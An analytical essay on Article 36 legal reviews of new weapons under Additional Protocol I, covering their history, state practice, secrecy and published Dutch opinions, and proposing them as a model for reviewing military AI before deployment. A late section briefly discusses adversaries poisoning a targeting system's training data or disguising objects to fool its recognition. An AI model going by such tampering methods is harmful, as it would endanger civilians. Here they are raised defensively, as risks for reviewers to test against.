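# Article 36 weapons reviews as a model for reviewing AI before deployment

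## What Article 36 requires and how a review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they put it into service. In this check, called a legal review, a state assesses for itself whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty, with over 170 states parties, that added rules on international armed conflict to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armed forces fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that Article 36 is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. Because the review takes place before a weapon is used, it is a possible model for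 pre-deployment review of AI, meaning any assessment that must or may take place before someone puts an AI system to use.

The idea that law should keep up with weapons is older than the Protocol. In 1868, after an international military commission met in St Petersburg at Russia's suggestion, the participating governments signed the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. They gave up projectiles under 400 grams that exploded or carried inflammable material. They reasoned that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that arms which needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men go beyond it. On the Declaration's 150th anniversary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and publishes guidance on legal reviews, described it as the first time that states officially renounced an inhumane weapon.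 A closing clause left room for a further understanding when science improved the armament of troops, but it did not oblige any state to examine its own weapons. Buchan, who counts the Declaration as an earlier treaty with a review obligation, reads a good deal into that clause.

That duty dates from 1977. McClelland (2003), who reviewed weapons for the British Army, explains in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* why the older methods of control were not enough. A state that faces limits on how it may use one weapon can develop another, and a state that faces a ban on a type of weapon can interpret the definition to exclude its own design. Article 36 requires each state to check its weapons development against its legal obligations.

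Article 36 is a single sentence. It applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", and requires the state to determine whether the Protocol or any other international rule that binds it would prohibit the use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters left the key terms undefined, so much of the working guidance comes from *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which the ICRC published in January 2006 with comments from government experts of ten countries.

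### Weapons, means and methods

Buchan says a weapon is widely understood to be an instrument that a force can use to conduct attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Some states extend this to harm inside computer networks, such as the deletion of data, so that code alone can be a weapon. The term also covers parts of the surrounding system that are integral to the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for instance, hold that a review of a missile system must consider its installed targeting sensor. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming projectile to engaging it.

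Means of warfare is a wider category that also covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. The definition goes back to McClelland, who gave the example of a mine clearance vehicle, which injures nobody but contributes directly to a force's offensive capability.

A method of warfare is how a force generally uses its weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attack by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. Lawyers disagree about how much detail the term covers. The ICRC includes the uses laid down in military doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force). McClelland excludes tactics and rules of engagement because they belong to a particular operation that no reviewer can anticipate, though a review may still comment on what future rules should contain.

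"New" means new to the state in question. A weapon that one army has used for decades still needs a review when another army first buys it. On McClelland's reading, however, a state need not review weapons it already had in service when it joined the Protocol. A modified weapon can also count as new if the modification changes what it does. In Buchan's examples, a drone made lighter and more fuel-efficient needs no new review, but software that guarded a state's own networks does if it is changed to pursue the enemy on the enemy's networks. Project Maven began as a US tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that this change of function calls for another review. Buchan and the ICRC also think a state should look again at its existing equipment after it takes on new treaty obligations.

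### Software that proposes targets

These definitions settle the easy cases, but not whether software that only advises needs a review. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which once activated can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, from decision-support systems, which inform a human decision but do not carry out the attack. Autonomous weapons clearly need a review. Blanchard and Bruun write that it is less clear how far decision-support systems need one, and that neither states nor experts have yet dealt with the question systematically.

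Two systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel, have become the test case. According to the press reports Buchan relies on, Lavender cross-references data to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Human analysts vet the suggestions, and senior intelligence officers make the final decision on targets.

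Buchan argues that both are still means of warfare, because the definition depends on what the equipment contributes to the force's ability to attack, not on who takes the last decision. Software that finds the enemy's fighters and buildings contributes directly, while software that maps terrain or helps a ship to navigate does not. McClelland similarly argued in 2003 that a communications system falls under Article 36 if it analyses target data and returns a target solution, but not if it merely displays the positions of military formations or passes the data along. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) also lists software for processing target data among the items that need a legal review.

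The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using a different classification. It classes AI built into weapons as a means of warfare and AI that influences how forces use weapons as a method, and calls for reviews of decision-making systems that affect the use of weapons. The distinction hardly matters for a party to the Protocol, because Article 36 covers both. It could matter in the United States, which is not a party and which, as Buchan notes, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A stand-alone program that generates targets might not be reviewed under such a policy. Israel is not a party either and does not consider itself bound by Article 36, so Lavender and Gospel illustrate what the duty would cover in a state that had accepted it more than what Israel owed under the treaty.

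The argument for including such software seems stronger, partly because the human decision can involve little judgement. Blanchard and Bruun report that Gospel leaves the formal authorisation of strikes to a person, but its design reportedly keeps the path from recommendation to attack short. Without good controls, a system like this could end up automating the decision in practice. It is more doubtful that a review would have prevented harm. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one, because the problem is less their design than how a force uses them and how many targets they produce.

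### From the first question to the decision

Article 36 prescribes no method, but the ICRC and Buchan describe nearly the same sequence of steps. Reviewers first determine whether Article 36 applies. A new tactical radio, for example, may fall outside it, and British reviewers record that finding as a "non-review".

If Article 36 applies, reviewers look for a rule about the specific weapon. Treaties ban or restrict biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and weapons that injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, among others. Treaties bind only the states that have joined them, so two states can review the same mine and properly reach opposite answers. Reviewers must also consider customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. The ICRC counts the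 bans on poison and on bullets that expand in the body as customary law.

If no specific rule settles the matter, the weapon must meet the general rules that govern all weapons. It must not be of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A state also may not use weapons that it expects to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature are prohibited too, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires.

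The rule on unnecessary suffering involves comparing the suffering a weapon causes with its military advantage. McClelland recounts that in the late 1990s the ICRC proposed identifying unlawful weapons from medical data, with thresholds such as a death rate above 25 per cent in the field or above 5 per cent in hospital. At a meeting in 2001, government experts objected that suffering could not be judged unnecessary without considering what the weapon achieved militarily, which the thresholds left out.

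Distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to apply in a review because commanders normally apply them case by case. These three rules on attacks require a force to aim only at military targets, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm. A reviewer can only ask whether the weapon can be used lawfully in situations the state can foresee, and on what conditions. For example, a force will struggle to lawfully use a weapon that destroys everything within a very wide radius against a target in a town, and the reviewer should say so in the approval.

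Commentators disagree about how much law a review should cover. Buchan reads "any other rule" literally and includes human rights and environmental law, so a system for mass surveillance would raise questions about privacy. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Interpretation of Article 36*, doubts that human rights would add to the protection the law of armed conflict already offers. Another disagreement concerns the Martens clause, a passage in the Protocol that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. The ICRC would test a weapon against this clause when no other rule applies. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this, but accepts that such a test would weigh heavily against weapons that target people autonomously.

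The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, approve it with conditions, or demand changes before approval. The ICRC holds that if the reviewer finds that the law prohibits the weapon, development or purchase must stop. National systems vary, and McClelland notes that some reviewers hold an effective veto while others give advice. Conditions belong in the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where the people who use the weapon will see them. For example, the law does not generally ban incendiary weapons but limits their use against people, so Buchan would have the reviewer restrict an autonomous incendiary weapon to structures and to vehicles with nobody in or near them.

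A review considers the weapon's normal or expected use. A state need not foresee every possible misuse, because someone can misuse almost any weapon. A precise missile does not become an unlawful weapon just because a commander could fire it at a school. This limit keeps the task manageable, but it makes the review depend heavily on what McClelland calls the concept of use, the document in which the military states how it intends to use the weapon. If that document describes the use too narrowly, even a conscientious review will miss uses it should have assessed.

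The review also covers only legality. A reviewer could properly approve a weapon that is inefficient, unethical and not worth its price. Reviewers still consider evidence about performance to answer legal questions, because accuracy bears on the rule of distinction and military usefulness bears on the ban on unnecessary suffering.

### An armed vehicle as a worked example

Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a mounted machine gun that selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, over stable terrain and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable terrain and in bad weather.

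Article 36 applies because the gun and the targeting software work as one weapon system. If the state has joined no treaty that bans or restricts such a vehicle, the only general rule in doubt is distinction. If the vehicle could not tell civilians from combatants anywhere, it would be indiscriminate by nature and the reviewer would have to reject it. But the tests have identified conditions in which it can tell them apart. The law would therefore prohibit its use in some circumstances but not all, and the reviewer should approve it with conditions.

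Buchan says only that the reviewer can give commanders a checklist of considerations. Based on the test results, these might include keeping the vehicle below the highest speed at which it performed reliably, sending it only over ground like the test ground, and switching off the targeting function if the weather worsens. But the tests cover only conditions that are all favourable or all unfavourable, and a commander may well want the vehicle to drive slowly along a good road in the rain. A careful reviewer would limit the approval to the combination that passed or ask for more trials, which the ICRC thinks a reviewing authority should have the power to order. The reviewer could also require a modification, such as a device that locks the gun above the approved speed, so that the limit no longer depends on anyone reading the checklist. The commander must still judge proportionality and precautions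 for each attack, because a reviewer cannot know in advance how many civilians will be near a particular target.

Conditions achieve less when a system's purpose is what makes it dangerous. Where's Daddy?, another system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, tracks targets to their homes, where an attack may well kill civilians. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of the risk of excessive harm, require them to estimate it carefully before every strike, and urge them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or choosing a less destructive munition. That advice is sensible, but the result still depends on the commander.

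### When states review, and who does it

The duty to review begins at the study stage, which includes research that a state pays companies or universities to do. A review at that stage can be light. It becomes more demanding during development, when there are prototypes and test results to examine, and may become lighter again at adoption if earlier reviews found no problem. Software that a state develops for its police comes under Article 36 once the state decides that it has a military application. The ICRC wants a state to complete a review before signing a contract to produce or buy a weapon. One reason to start early is that procurement can take years, and a state does not want to pay for a weapon and then find that it cannot lawfully use it.

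A state that buys a weapon has to conduct its own review, whatever the seller or another government has concluded. States have different treaty obligations and interpret shared ones differently, which is why the UK Ministry of Defence reviews equipment that an ally already has in service. The buyer may also intend to use the weapon in a way the seller never considered. Sellers also have an interest in the outcome of the review, and McClelland warns that manufacturers' documents emphasize a weapon's strengths and may make impressive claims about its accuracy, its effects or even its legality. These claims are harder for a buyer to check than for a developer, because commercial secrecy and national security can prevent the buyer from seeing the full scientific record.

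Article 36 does not say who should conduct reviews, and fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. The ICRC reads the article as requiring a formal procedure and a standing mechanism to carry it out. Buchan disagrees, and would accept an ad hoc committee, a single official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Jevglevskaja argues that the law does not require a permanent body, but that states that regularly develop or buy weapons must have a coherent way of examining them. McClelland notes that a committee brings together several kinds of expertise but meets seldom, especially if its members are senior, while an individual can consult experts as needed but may end up with a backlog. The case for using specialists is strong for AI. Buchan, who allows field reviews in principle, doubts that a commander would have the technical knowledge to review a complex AI system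 or be able to reach people who have it.

In Britain, serving military lawyers conduct the reviews. According to a March 2016 description by the UK Ministry of Defence, they work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a think tank inside the ministry but outside the chains of command of the navy, army and air force. Each service supplies one lawyer. They conduct reviews at three points in a purchase: at "Initial Gate", when the ministry commits funds to developing a capability; at "Main Gate", when it commits fully to buying a particular piece of equipment; and when the finished equipment enters service.

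One lawyer follows the project throughout and receives the results of tests and trials, including live firing and computer modelling. The draft review cites this material in footnotes so that later readers can see the evidence for each conclusion. The procurement team then checks the draft, mainly to confirm that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer must approve and sign the final version. When a weapon is needed urgently on the battlefield, the lawyers may give their advice orally and supply the full written version later, when troops may already have the weapon.

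## How many states conduct reviews, and what outsiders can check

Few states have described their reviews as openly as Britain, and nobody knows how many conduct them. In 2005, outsiders could identify formal, full-time review programmes in only nine of the 166 states then party to the Protocol. By September 2016 the Protocol had 174 parties, and Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told a meeting in Sanremo that 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews. The ICRC summarises the meeting in *Legal review of new weapons*. Earlier that year, the British non-profit Article 36, which campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, gave a looser figure of "less than thirty" states with known review processes in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016). Buchan (2026) repeats a figure of "fewer than 20" from an article of July 2019, and no newer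 count seems to have replaced it.

These figures measure different things, so the rise from nine does not prove that the practice has spread. Counting only full-time programmes is stricter than counting any review process. Germany, for example, reviewed weapons before it set up a permanent steering group in 2015, but a count of standing bodies would have left it out until then. Giacca's figure is not strictly a share of the parties, because its examples include the United States, which is not a party. More importantly, the counts include only states whose review procedures are publicly known. The true number could be higher if some states review weapons without announcing it, or lower if some procedures exist mainly on paper.

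It is easier to check whether a particular state conducts reviews than to check how many states do. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the systems of nine states: the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries, namely Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. Australia and Russia outlined their procedures in 2015 at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Israel brings the number of named states to twelve. Even these states do not review everything. Germany and the United Kingdom exclude nuclear weapons, and by 2017 the Dutch commission had reviewed only one method of warfare.

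### Why so few are known

Article 36 requires a state to reach a conclusion about a weapon, but not to disclose that conclusion or that it conducted a review. Under Article 84 of the Protocol, other parties may ask to be informed about a state's procedure, but no international body checks whether the procedure exists or works. A party that ignores its duty to review therefore runs little risk of discovery. Goussac and Liivoja recall in the *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog hosted at the US military academy at West Point, that some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons during the drafting of the Protocol. The proposal found little support, and the national duty in Article 36 took its place.

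Some of the states that say nothing about reviews surely don't conduct them. Giacca said that many parties rely on information from manufacturers and on other states' reviews, although each state has its own duty to review. A small defence ministry may not have the people to do the work properly. Belgium's commission has six permanent members, including a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology, and can call in the ballistics department of the country's military academy. Sweden's delegation, which includes lawyers, doctors and weapons engineers, conducts only two or three reviews a year. For a country that buys fewer weapons than Sweden, a standing body would be expensive for the amount of work it did.

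A state that wants to start reviewing weapons also has no standard method to copy. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) counts this lack among the main limits on the usefulness of reviews. Commercial worries may also discourage states from conducting them. At the Sanremo meeting, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a Russian professor of international law, mentioned states that fear reviews could compromise their arms exports, and argued that reviewing was still in their interest.

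### States outside the Protocol

Lawyers disagree about whether states that have not joined the Protocol must review their weapons anyway. Such a duty could come from customary law, which requires that states widely follow a rule and believe they are bound by it. Buchan describes a difficulty called the Baxter paradox. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose behaviour could show that the rule exists independently. International courts have sometimes responded by treating very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, and the argument is stronger if successive treaties contain the same rule. Article 36 might seem to qualify, because the Protocol has many parties and, on Buchan's reading, the article has a forerunner in the St Petersburg Declaration.

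But most of those parties probably do not comply, which makes their membership poor evidence of a general practice. Non-parties' behaviour carries particular weight, and it does not support a customary duty either. Among them, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews, and neither accepts that custom obliges it to. The United States has said in Geneva that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a CCW meeting in 2016 that reviews were "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a customary duty. Jevglevskaja, in *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* (2021), also finds no customary rule that matches Article 36. Some experts have proposed a narrower customary duty to review a weapon just before fielding it. Jevglevskaja rejects that too, because state practice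 is lacking and there is no sign that states feel bound.

In 2019 the ICRC said that the requirement to review new weapons also flows from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for those treaties. Buchan partly agrees, reasoning that a state that must ensure respect for IHL has to keep weapons that can never comply with it off the battlefield and restrict those that comply only in some circumstances, so it must examine them first. But on this view the duty arises only before a weapon enters service and covers only IHL, while Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers all international law that binds the state.

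This narrower duty is easier to defend than a customary version of Article 36 because it does not depend on how many states already conduct reviews. A government can hardly ensure that its troops obey the law if nobody has checked whether their weapons can be used lawfully. But Jevglevskaja's finding about state practice suggests that few governments outside the Protocol have concluded that they need to review their weapons.

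The United States reviews the legality of its weapons without having accepted a treaty duty to do so. The Department of Defense has required these reviews since 1974, three years before the Protocol. It has no single reviewing body, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own regulations. Its lawyers ask much the same questions about a weapon as reviewers elsewhere, but a lawyer acting alone generally cannot impose conditions on its use.

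The policy went further than Article 36 in some respects. When Boulanin and Verbruggen described it in 2017, three senior defence officials also had to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But the department had no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare, and a government can change a policy without breaking a treaty.

### What secrecy hides

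States that describe their review procedures usually do not release the reviews themselves. The United States classifies its records because they contain military secrets and manufacturers' proprietary data, although its lawyers share reviews among defence offices and can pass some information to a foreign buyer. Belgium does not classify its reviews but restricts them to officials who need to know. Sweden and New Zealand are more open, since the public can request official documents under their access laws. Even the ICRC, which asks states to share how they review weapons, does not insist that they share the results.

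States have serious reasons for withholding their reviews. Boddens Hosang (2024), in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series*, lists national security, relations with countries that supplied information in confidence, and the commercial interests of manufacturers. But Boddens Hosang, who heads international law at the Dutch defence ministry and is secretary of its review commission, thinks these reasons seldom justify withholding a whole document. Manufacturers and the trade press already publish a good deal about most weapons. The sensitive information is usually about how a force will use a weapon in a particular operation, which a weapons review does not cover. Officials can black out a sentence or put the secret details in a separate annex.

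The Dutch ministry has acted on this view. Until 2019 it did not publish its commission's opinions. It then re-examined all of them, and in 2020 the commission advised the minister to release almost all of the old ones and to publish new ones whenever possible.

Where a government publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular weapon was reviewed, what evidence the lawyers saw or what conditions they set. If troops then use the weapon unlawfully, outsiders cannot tell whether the troops ignored a condition or acted within an approval that the reviewers should have refused. The people with most at stake are the least able to ask about the review. *The roles of civil society in the development of standards around new weapons* (Rappert, Moyes and colleagues, 2012) points out that states often develop weapons expecting to use them among foreign populations, to whom the responsible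 officials are barely accountable.

### Weapons that reviews have stopped or changed

Documented cases of a review stopping a weapon are very hard to find. In 2016 the organisation Article 36 reported a lack of evidence that national reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. This may be partly because some weapons are dropped or altered before they are formally rejected. Dutch officials warn the requesting service early if a refusal is likely, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. Sweden's delegation encourages the authority concerned to modify the design or limit the weapon's use. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that reviews achieve nothing, but supporters of reviews cannot point to a record of success either.

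Changes to how forces use a weapon are better documented. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that by 2017 the Dutch commission had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and its Belgian counterpart had recommended safety distances for projectiles designed not to kill.

A published Dutch opinion, *Advies ter zake gebruik van: FN-303*, shows such limits in detail. In it, the commission's working group, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, assessed a compressed-air launcher that the military police wanted for riot control. In one of 39 test shots, fired from three metres, the projectile tore the simulated skin. In Boston in 2004, a projectile from the same model had hit a student in the eye and killed her. The reviewers found no rule prohibiting the launcher, but concluded that the armed forces should treat it as a weapon, not as a safe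 alternative to one. They also ruled out its use against visibly pregnant women and people visibly under 12 or over 65. They admitted that they lacked both the data and the capacity to calculate the risk of internal injury, and relied on judgements in the literature.

The opinion also contains a mistake that outsiders can find only because the document is public. The reviewers compared the impact with a threshold for torn skin of 22 joules per square centimetre, but they divided the projectile's energy by its diameter instead of its cross-sectional area. For a shot from three metres at room temperature they got 18, but the correct figure is about 13, so the error overstates how close the shot comes to that threshold. The reviewers also cite a stricter threshold, equal to 10 joules per square centimetre, which the same shot exceeds, yet they describe the risk of torn skin as very small.

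Two other Dutch opinions raise questions about the timing of reviews and the evidence behind them. In *Advies ter zake gebruik van: FAP 20 mm munitie en KETF 35 mm munitie* (2022), the working group allowed two types of ammunition that break up into tungsten fragments, on condition that specialists further assess the risks to health and the environment. The opinion lists the Netherlands among the countries already using both types, so the review either came late or repeated an earlier one. *Advies ter zake gebruik van: M1156 Precision Guidance Kit* (2022), on a device that guides artillery shells, cites only two pages from defence websites and a Wikipedia article. The reviewers may have had better information that they did not list, but the opinion gives little evidence of how well they tested the manufacturer's claims.

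### Attempts to spread the practice

SIPRI produced its compendium to encourage more states to conduct reviews and give them models to copy. It sent a questionnaire to the authorities in each country, so the nine entries are largely the governments' own accounts of their review systems. At an earlier SIPRI seminar, states compared their experience with automated and autonomous weapons under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

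Australia has since taken the lead with three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. Its defence force hosted the first in Sydney in March 2023, with participants from governments, universities, industry and the ICRC. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Sanders and Cavdarski 2024, in Articles of War) reports that the discussion started from 18 points drawn from a decade of written submissions to the CCW talks. The participants expanded these into 30 elements of possible good practice. Sanders and Cavdarski also found that the positions on legal reviews in those submissions had barely developed in ten years.

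Experts from eight states came to the second meeting, in Sydney in April 2024. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that government experts spent the first day describing their national practice, and that the group later discussed what industry should contribute and how much states should disclose. All the states except Singapore were among the twelve already known to have a review system. The other seven were Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Wolf and colleagues describe the group as a community of "like-minded States" and concede that legal review remains "far from universal".

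At the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, the Australian government worked with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts again presented their national practice. Participants also considered what the ICRC, civil society and academics were doing to support reviews. Later that year, Goussac and Liivoja were preparing a guide to good practice with four other specialists, based on states' submissions and consultations with governments, industry, civil society and academics.

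## What AI makes harder to review

Autonomous weapons, the subject of the Australian expert meetings, change what a reviewer has to decide. When lawyers review a rifle, they check that soldiers can use it lawfully, and leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to whoever decides on each attack. An autonomous weapon carries out part of that task after the last human decision. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, concluded that the lawful use of such a weapon depends mainly on whether the system itself operates within the rules on targeting. The reviewer therefore has to predict how well it will do so in places and situations nobody has yet seen.

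Machines vary in how much of the task they take over. According to Boulanin, some weapons in 2015 could recognise simple objects such as tanks and radars, but none could judge proportionality by weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, and it is easier to review because testers can count how often a system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Proportionality judgements are much harder to score because experienced commanders may disagree about the right answer.

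AI remains hard to review even when a person is kept in the process. Boulanin describes automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for information that contradicts it. Reviewers of software that only proposes targets must therefore consider how operators will behave when using it, as well as how accurate it is.

### Four technical difficulties

Developers often cannot explain why a neural network, a kind of AI model that learns from examples, produces a particular output. A weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests, but Buchan warns that without a technical explanation this may be "more luck than judgement". Suppose a system has learned to recognise fighters partly by the pickup trucks around them. It could perform well in one region and fail in another where farmers drive the same trucks. Article 36 requires states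 to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use, so opacity alone is not a reason to reject it. But the reviewer has little basis for assuming that good results will hold in untested situations, and should limit the approval to conditions close to those tested.

Unrepresentative training data can cause failures even in a system that developers understand fairly well. The data may be incomplete, biased or artificially generated. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call such systems brittle, because their performance can degrade when conditions differ from those in the training data. This matters for the rule of distinction, because a reviewer might find a weapon lawful in the desert where its developers collected their images but unlawful in a crowded city.

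A system that keeps learning after approval can develop behaviour that was absent when the reviewer examined it. Supplier updates can also introduce new behaviour, though they arrive at a known time. In both cases, the legal finding may no longer hold for the system in use. The reviewer can approve only a fixed version, or make approval depend on continued monitoring.

An enemy can also deceive the system. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Goussac and Liivoja add that an adversary may tamper with the training data, causing mistakes that tests under normal conditions would not reveal. Armies routinely try to deceive each other, so a weapon's expected use includes facing an enemy who does. For that reason, the argument a state might make that this is misuse, which a review need not foresee, seems weak.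 The reviewer should ask for tests against deception and treat poor results as evidence about distinction.

According to Buchan, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict it to defensive use or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

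*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes how Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and how Ukraine has responded with drones that can conduct part of an attack autonomously. A requirement for constant, direct human control would rule out using these drones under jamming, which is what Ukraine wants them for. Reviewers will come under pressure to accept test results in place of that control.

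### What a clean test record supports

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification, but this is difficult to do for machine learning. Reviewers depend mainly on simulations and operational trials, which Goussac and Boulanin say give only a partial picture of how a system performs and fails. Boulanin quotes two specialists, Backstrom and Henderson, who warned that reliability is subject to "statistical confidence bounds" and that no single pass/fail test can establish it.

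Suppose a target-recognition system makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because a system with a higher error rate would make at least one error in more than 95 per cent of such test series. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

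If the system makes no errors in 300 trials, the tester can support a claim that its error rate is below 1 per cent. A claim of less than 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 trials without an error. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent.

Even after a perfect test score, these bounds allow for many mistakes. If a force used the system to classify 5,000 vehicles, an error rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 50 mistakes. The law sets no acceptable rate. Boulanin says the accuracy a weapon needs in identifying targets, whether 80 per cent or 100 per cent, depends on the target, the weapon's effect and the environment. A reviewer might tolerate more errors from a system that intercepts missiles over the open sea than from one that fires at people in a town.

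The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. If testers drive past the same ten dummy targets 30 times each, they learn much less than they would from 300 separate encounters. If they spread 300 trials evenly over six combinations of terrain and weather, each combination gets 50, and a clean record supports only a bound of about 6 per cent for each. The trials support no bound for a combination the testers never tried, such as the armed vehicle driving slowly in the rain. Ordinary trials also do not show how the system will perform against an enemy who searches for the cases it gets wrong.

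A test result applies only to the version tested. An update may change the error rate, and it is hard to argue that the old trials still apply without an explanation of how the model works. Simulation makes it cheaper to run thousands of new trials, but the resulting bound on the error rate applies to performance in the simulator, which may leave out conditions that cause failures in the field. Boulanin calls cost perhaps the most fundamental obstacle to testing, especially for states that buy their equipment ready-made.

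### When a changing system needs another review

Lawyers disagree about how often a state must review a weapon that keeps changing. Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders take a similar position in a 2023 article on the usefulness of weapons reviews. Buchan rejects continuous review because Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, and he thinks an existing weapon becomes new again only after a material change.

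Other authorities allow for a lower threshold. The ICRC holds that Article 36 still covers weapons modified after an initial review, and British policy requires a further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability". Goussac and Liivoja also point to common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, the general duty to ensure respect for IHL. They consider it a more natural basis for reviewing systems that change in service, because its wording is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use.

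A supplier might update an armed drone's recognition model every two weeks. That would be fast for a weapon but not for software. Representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines run to weeks or months.

If every update required a full review, this one drone would need 26 reviews a year, while Sweden's delegation conducts two or three a year for all the weapons it examines. Supporting a claim each time that the error rate is below 1 per cent would take 7,800 trials a year without an error. Reviewers would probably start approving updates with little scrutiny, or the military would stop installing them. Delaying an update can also create legal problems, since the update may correct a fault that endangers civilians.

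Buchan's rule avoids this workload, but it is hard to apply. A reviewer can tell from a description that making a drone lighter is immaterial. But retraining the drone's model to recognise camouflaged trucks may make the model worse at recognising ambulances, even though the drone's purpose has not changed. Somebody has to test the new version to find out whether the change is material. Small changes can also accumulate, so the tester should compare each version with the one the reviewer approved as well as the previous one.

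It seems best to combine routine testing with further review in certain cases. In the original approval, the reviewer could specify tests that every update must pass and limits on how far performance may shift. Engineers would run the tests, and the reviewer would reassess the drone if it failed them or the military wanted to use it differently. The organisation Article 36 also suggests repeating the review when there is new evidence of harm, which would catch failures that the tests had missed.

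This arrangement is compatible with Buchan's reading of the treaty. It also achieves much of what supporters of lifelong review want, because monitoring a weapon throughout its service does not require repeating the whole legal analysis. It works less well for a weapon that learns while in use, because there is no separate update to hold back and test. A material change might affect what the weapon does before anyone notices it. The case for continuous monitoring is therefore much stronger for such a weapon, and a reviewer who doubts that the military can provide it should require the learning function to stay off during operations.

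### Proposals for adapting the review

Sanders and Copeland concluded in 2020 that the traditional method was not sufficient for autonomous weapons. Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, has since developed an additional step called a functional review. *A Functional Approach* (Copeland, 2024) starts from the tasks the software performs, such as identifying a target, and examines those that the rules on targeting regulate.

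For each task, reviewers identify the relevant rules and decide what standard of compliance the system must meet. They describe where and how the military will use it, obtain performance data and assess the legal risk in each setting. They then determine how much human control the task needs and confirm who is responsible. The tests use realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, because a system may perform a task lawfully under some conditions but not others.

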